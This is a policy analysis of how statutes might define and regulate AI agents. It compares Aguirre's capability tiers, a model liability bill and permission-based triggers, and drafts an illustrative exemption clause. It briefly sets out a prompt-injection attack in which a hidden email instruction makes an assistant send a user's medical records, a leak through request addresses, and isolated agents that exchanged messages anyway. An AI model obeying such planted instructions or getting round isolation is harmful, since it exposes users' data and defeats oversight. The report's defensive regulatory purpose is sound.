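Evaluators inside the AI laboratories may have the deepest access. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. These commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on whether the evaluators can choose their own tests and publish their findings. With enough access, they could try training a model further and answer questions about its abilities that the screening company cannot. But they would be working at the company that makes the model, so an authority or auditor would still have to inspect the scaffold, the employers' settings and the logs of rejected applicants, which are held elsewhere.

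## How could a statute be drafted to cope with these problems?

The wording of a legal category largely determines how hard it is to check. An inspector can find out whether a program has access to a bank account much faster than she can decide whether it is "autonomous". Drafters can therefore make enforcement easier by basing the test on facts that are easy to check. Existing proposals rely on a system's properties, uses, size or permissions, or on the conduct of its users.

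### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

In his 2025 essay, Anthony Aguirre argues for building AI tools while stopping short of systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the three properties as follows:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can perform, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots are examples.
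- It has strong generality if it has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not.
- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold qualifies and GPT-4 does not.

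The duties increase with the number of strong properties. Several of these duties involve a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

| Tier | Trigger | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
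| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that major harm is unlikely enough, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus requirements such as controllability and a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | More than $10^{27}$ operations in training or $10^{20}$ per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

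The best argument for this scheme is that a system usually needs several of these properties to do great harm. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* gives two examples of systems with only one, an auction bidding bot that is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and a small language model that is only general. A developer who wants lighter duties can give up one of the properties, which normally makes the product less dangerous. Aguirre compares tools to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, but he still expects them to bring risks such as help with chemical weapons, better scams and job losses.

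However, counting properties gives autonomy, generality and intelligence equal weight. Aguirre lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and video games, as strong in generality and intelligence, so it belongs in RT-2 and needs registration and audits. A trading bot that is strong only in autonomy is in RT-1, although it can lose its owner's savings.

The words "can easily be made to perform" can also change a system's tier. They do not appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), an earlier version of the tiers from the organisation that published Aguirre's essay. That version puts o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in Tier 2. Without those words, a chatbot built on an expert-level general model would stay in Tier 2 until somebody put it in a loop. Because adding the loop takes an afternoon, the words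 arguably put the chatbot in Tier 3 from the start. This prevents an easy evasion of Tier 3, but it also removes most of the difference between the two tiers for today's strongest models.

Aguirre would also make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems strictly liable for harm. Ordinary liability, which in the United States usually requires fault, would still apply to AI that is weak, narrow or passive. He defines passive AI as very limited in its ability to act without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". A system needs only one of these three labels to avoid strict liability, so the trading bot could avoid it by qualifying as narrow. Its developer would still have to pay for losses caused by negligence, so misclassifying the bot here would be less serious than exempting it from a safety rule altogether.

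The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, imposes strict liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Liability doesn't depend on whether the model is autonomous, and a model's autonomous behaviour is no defence. Liability applies only if the developer has carried out a training run of more than $10^{26}$ operations and the model works in at least two cognitive domains and is capable of causing such a catastrophe. The last condition is easy to prove after a disaster because the model has just caused one. The developer of a harmless product owes nothing, even if a court would have misclassified the product, because no case arises. But the bill doesn't cover an agent that causes many small losses unless they add up to a catastrophe.

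The bill also shows how easily an exemption for narrow systems can be misdrafted. It provides that a model designed and deployed only for a single, well-defined task is not a "high-capability AI model", but it never defines that term, and its main liability rule applies to a "frontier AI model". A court would probably treat the two terms as equivalent, but a plaintiff could argue that the exemption has no effect.

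### Regulating conduct

Legislatures could also regulate conduct without defining the technology. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI, and advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns". Insurance Journal (2019) recounts some of their examples. A 1980s cybersecurity statute's definition of "federal interest computers" came to cover many refrigerators, because its drafters did not foresee how many products would contain a computer. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 instead restricted getting around the tests and other barriers that ticket websites use to keep out bots, so Congress did not have to define a scalper's bot.

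The ticket law works well partly because the websites had already built the barriers. Where a bank or tax office requires a person to confirm a transaction, a legislature could similarly prohibit anyone from using software to get around that step. A court would then need to decide only whether somebody had bypassed it. It would not matter whether the software was a simple script or an AI agent.

When the law must distinguish robots from people or other machines, Casey and Lemley would have courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a written definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to issue it and keep it in force for as short a time as possible. This would have helped with autodialers, because Congress left their statutory definition unchanged as it became outdated.

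A law about conduct applies only if somebody has behaved wrongly. Lemley and Casey (2019) point out that the owners of a harmful robot may have done nothing meaningfully wrong. A court can threaten to punish a person for disobeying an order, but it is much less clear how it would order a robot not to do something.

Conduct rules also cannot replace every definition. Once the tax product has filed 10,000 false returns, it is too late to tell its maker to keep logs. A legislature that wants logs, registration or a way to stop a system has to say in advance which systems need them.

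### Lists and numbers that officials can change

A list of uses is easier to apply than a definition of agency, because a company can check whether its product's use is on the list. A list can also separate systems that have the same design but affect people differently, such as an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes.

However, a list leaves out harms that nobody thought to include. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that is not high-risk and is sold purely as software probably also falls outside the EU's general product safety law. The EU's cybersecurity rules may cover it, but they concern protection against attacks. No general rule requires the maker of such an agent to show before sale that it will not harm people in normal operation. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas that the Act already lists.

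Numerical limits can be updated in a similar way. Keep the Future Human proposes that an international agency could lower the computing cap if better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous, or raise it if doing so became safe. Its scheme also counts the computing power used to train a "teacher" model towards the total of any model distilled from it. This closes a gap in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, though the distilled model's developer then needs records from whoever trained the teacher.

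A threshold's legal force depends on whether it is in the statute or in guidelines. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Commission's one-third figure for modified models is only in guidelines, so a court could choose another test. The figure above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk is in the AI Act itself, so companies cannot treat it as advice. A statute could set a binding number and let a regulator change it within stated limits, after publishing reasons.

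However often officials update it, a computing figure does not distinguish tools from agents, because turning one into the other takes no training.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm. These would follow the legislature's purpose more closely than categories based on a system's properties or a numerical threshold. But somebody would have to estimate how much harm a product will do before anyone has used it, and the company that knows the product best would benefit from a low estimate.

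### From an inventory of actions to a trigger

Nannini and colleagues designed their inventory of actions, data, connected systems and affected people to show which existing laws apply to an agent. A provider checks whether each of the agent's tools processes personal data, connects to a device such as a smart meter, publishes on a platform or operates in a regulated sector.

A legislature could turn the same inventory into a trigger for new duties. Instead of asking whether a product is an agent, the statute would ask whether it has permission to do any of these things:

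- run code;
- spend money;
- contact people or organisations other than its user;
- carry out actions without approval.

The legislature could attach a different duty to each permission. A product that can spend money might need a spending limit, and one that can contact strangers might have to identify itself. The tax product would qualify under the third item because it sends returns to the tax office.

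An inspector can check most of these permissions in the software's settings and accounts, without judging the model's goals or intelligence. Basing duties on them also gives companies a useful incentive, because a company that removes its product's access to payments to avoid a duty also removes the product's direct means of spending money. Only instructing the model not to make payments would leave those means in place. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a program that summarises emails, which should connect to the inbox through an interface that can read messages but has no command to send or delete them.

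Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Nannini and colleagues describe a "rule of 2" that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action affecting people. Suppose an email assistant can read a stranger's message, search its user's medical records and send replies. The stranger could hide an instruction in the message telling the assistant to send him the records. Removing any one of the three abilities would stop this attack, but a statute that regulated each permission separately might allow all three.

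A list of permissions can also be too crude. Nannini and colleagues criticise the setting "all financial actions require approval" because it treats a small routine payment like a large one that might breach sanctions. They would have software assess each action's risk as it happens. This would reduce unnecessary interruptions, but the inspector would have to check a risk calculation as well as a list of permissions.

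The inventory is reliable only while the list of tools stays fixed. Some agents can find and connect to new tools during use, and Nannini and colleagues say neither the draft European standards nor any published guidance deals with this. Even with a fixed list, nobody can test every way of combining the tools, because an agent with $k$ tools that takes $n$ steps can follow up to $k^n$ sequences, or a million for ten tools and six steps. A statute should therefore regulate which tools an agent has, without assuming that anyone has examined everything it could do with them.

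### Who must prove it, and for how long

A statute could presume that every AI system is an agent unless its provider proves otherwise, which would put the burden of proof on the party that has the code and logs. Keep the Future Human proposes a similar rule for exemptions from strict liability. A developer who claims that a system is weak, narrow or passive would have to prepare a safety case and have an agency or an accredited auditor approve it.

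The presumption is fair only if an honest provider can rebut it, for example by showing that its software has no payment function. If the statute instead required proof that a model has no goals, which a provider cannot give, every system would in practice be classified as an agent.

Prior approval also takes a lot of staff. If 5,000 products claimed the exemption and an official spent two days on each, the work would take 10,000 days, or about 45 people for a year. The AI Act instead lets providers declare certain systems exempt from the high-risk class, but requires them to register. Nannini and colleagues report that in March 2026 the European Parliament and the Council both rejected a proposal to abolish this registration. A register costs less than prior approval and helps officials decide where to look, but a false claim can stand until someone examines it.

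The favoured status could also lapse when a system stops meeting its conditions. Nannini and colleagues recommend keeping dated records of an agent's tools, memory and rules, so that a provider can compare the current system with the one it assessed. The list of tools is the most useful record for establishing a lapse, because a new tool is added on a specific date, while a gradual change in the model's behaviour has no such date. EU guidance on product law has the same difficulty with gradual change, because its test for modified software assumes separate updates.

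A lapse can be harsh on people who did nothing wrong. If a provider adds a messaging tool, its customers may suddenly have a product that no longer meets the law. A grace period would help them, but it would also leave the new tool in use without the duties meant for it. The legislature could allow 30 days for most tools and none for payment tools.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any existing or proposed law. It combines a test based on permissions with a presumption, a lapse and a power to update.

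> **Limited-action systems**
>
> (1) The provider of an AI system must enter it in the public register. Unless the system is a limited-action system, the provider must also keep logs of its actions and maintain a means of stopping it.
>
> (2) An AI system is a limited-action system while its provider's declaration is on the public register and all of these conditions are true:
>
> (a) the system cannot run code it has written or received, move money or other assets, or send anything to a person or computer other than its user's;
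>
> (b) software outside the model enforces condition (a), and no setting available to the user removes the limits;
>
> (c) the declaration lists every tool, account and data source that the system can reach, and the system cannot add to them.
>
> (3) In a dispute, the provider must prove that the conditions are true.
>
> (4) A person who gives a limited-action system a tool, account or data source not listed in its declaration becomes the provider of the resulting system.
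>
> (5) The regulator may amend condition (a) after publishing its reasons, and must review it every two years.

The clause does not mention goals, intelligence or autonomy. It also makes no exception for actions that a user approves, since a system could then qualify for the exception just by adding a "Submit" button.

### Five systems under the clause

The table compares the clause with Aguirre's tiers. The Future of Life Institute places AlphaFold in Tier 1, and the other systems' tiers come from applying Aguirre's definitions. The thermostat learns its owner's habits, and the chatbot uses an expert-level general model but can only answer questions.

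| System | Aguirre's tier | Favoured under the clause? | Is that the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | RT-0 | Yes, unless it goes online | Not if it only downloads a weather forecast |
| Credit-scoring model | RT-0, or RT-1 if it matches experts | Yes | No, because the score may decide who gets a loan |
| Protein-structure predictor | RT-1 | Yes | Yes, though more dangerous biological models would qualify too |
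| Chatbot | RT-2, or RT-3 if easy conversion counts | Yes | Yes, for duties that concern actions |
| Chatbot in a loop with a payment tool | RT-3 | No | Yes |

A thermostat that only controls its owner's boiler qualifies. If it also downloads the weather forecast, it fails condition (a), because it sends a request to somebody else's computer. The drafter could allow requests that only read from a listed source. But an assistant with access to private files could leak their contents by putting them in the address of such a request. An inspector would then have to check what the requests contain as well as where they go.

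The clause also exempts software that controls an industrial furnace, if the software sends commands only to its user's equipment. Adding "operate physical equipment" to condition (a) would cover the furnace, but the thermostat would lose its exemption. Limiting the addition to equipment that can cause serious injury would separate most cases like the furnace from those like the thermostat, although the inspector would have to judge what counts as serious. The legislature could instead list types of equipment, which would be more precise but would miss new types.

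The clause works worst for the credit-scoring model. The model sends the lender a number and takes none of the prohibited actions, but the *SCHUFA* case shows that such a number can determine whether someone gets a loan. The drafter could exclude every system whose output causes other software to act. That would cover automatic loan refusals, but it would also cover spam filters, and it would still miss cases where a loan officer always follows the score.

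A list of excluded uses, such as decisions on credit, jobs and housing, would be more precise. But the legislature would have to keep the list current, and the list would not cover a general chatbot that a loan officer chooses to consult. A simpler fix is to state that the exemption removes only the duties to keep logs and provide a way to stop the system, and that credit and discrimination law still apply. Loan applicants would keep those protections, though the clause would still not require the credit model's provider to keep logs.

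The clause sensibly exempts a protein-structure predictor, because a researcher reads its prediction and decides what to do. But it would also exempt a model that designs new toxins, because the clause limits a system's actions and not the information it provides. To deny that model the exemption, the legislature would have to add a test of biological capability. The test could miss dangerous abilities, and makers of harmless research tools might have to pay for it too.

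**Chatbot.** If the duties concern only actions, the statute also treats the chatbot correctly. But many commercial chatbots can search the web or run small programs to do arithmetic, so they would not be exempt. The drafter could permit code that runs in a sealed environment without network access. This would exempt a chatbot that only adds up expenses, but somebody would have to check that the environment is sealed, and OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages.

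**Chatbot with a payment tool.** The chatbot loses its exemption as soon as somebody connects a payment tool, and that person becomes the provider of the resulting system and is responsible for it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill does the opposite. It exempts unaffiliated businesses that "wrap" or "orchestrate" a model and makes the model's developer liable. The developer can usually afford to pay more, and the institute worries that developers use contracts to pass liability to businesses that cannot test the model. But the person who adds the payment tool is the one who can set its spending limit.

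Under the illustrative clause, the result is the same if the payment tool can spend only €5 a day. An exception for small payments would spare a program that buys bus tickets, but if 100,000 people used the program and a fault made every copy spend its full €5, they would lose €500,000 in a day. A limit on the provider's total payments would prevent this, but an inspector would need records from all the provider's customers to check compliance.

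### The cost of errors in both directions

The clause makes mistakes in both directions, so a legislature has to decide which kind it can better afford. Suppose the duties cost each provider $B$ a year, a risky product would otherwise do harm worth $H$, and the duties would prevent a share $r$ of that harm. If a fraction $p$ of the products in a borderline group are risky, covering the whole group is worthwhile when

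$$p \cdot r \cdot H > B$$

The figures in the table are invented to show how the answer changes.

| Case | Cost of duties per product | Harm per risky product | Share prevented | Share that must be risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and a means of stopping a payment agent | €20,000 | €2 million | 50% | More than 2% |
| Only an entry in a register for the same agent | €500 | €2 million | 5% | More than 0.5% |
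| Logs and a means of stopping a program that sends unwanted texts | €20,000 | €30,000 | 50% | Never worthwhile |

In the last case, even if every product were risky, the duties would cost more than the harm they would prevent. This supports Weitzel's view that rules for autonomous weapons can cover too much and rules for telemarketing too little. It also explains why a broad definition can be reasonable for a register but not for expensive audits.

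The formula leaves out who is harmed by each kind of error. If the clause wrongly burdens a thermostat maker, the company sees the expense and can ask the regulator to amend condition (a). If it wrongly exempts a scoring model, the rejected applicants may never learn that software was involved. The regulator will therefore hear more about overly strict rules than overly lax ones, and two-yearly reviews based mainly on complaints would tend to widen the exemption.

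A regulator could correct for this by examining a random sample of exempt products before each review. If 20 of 400 were risky, the estimated share would be 5%, which in the first case would be enough to justify the full duties. The legislature can also limit the harm from a mistaken exemption by leaving liability in place. The provider of an exempt scoring model would not have to keep the logs the clause requires, but an applicant who discovered an unlawful rejection could still sue.
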